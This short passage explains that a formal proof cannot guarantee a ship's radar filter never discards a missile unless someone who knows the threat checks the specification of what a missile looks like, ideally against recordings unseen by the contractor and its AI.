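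A proof is less help with the radar filter's main job, which is never to discard a missile. A computer can't check this until somebody has defined what a missile looks like in radar echoes. If that definition leaves out one type of missile, the ship will still miss that type even though the proof is valid. Someone who knows the threat has to check the definition, preferably against recordings that neither the contractor nor its AI has seen.
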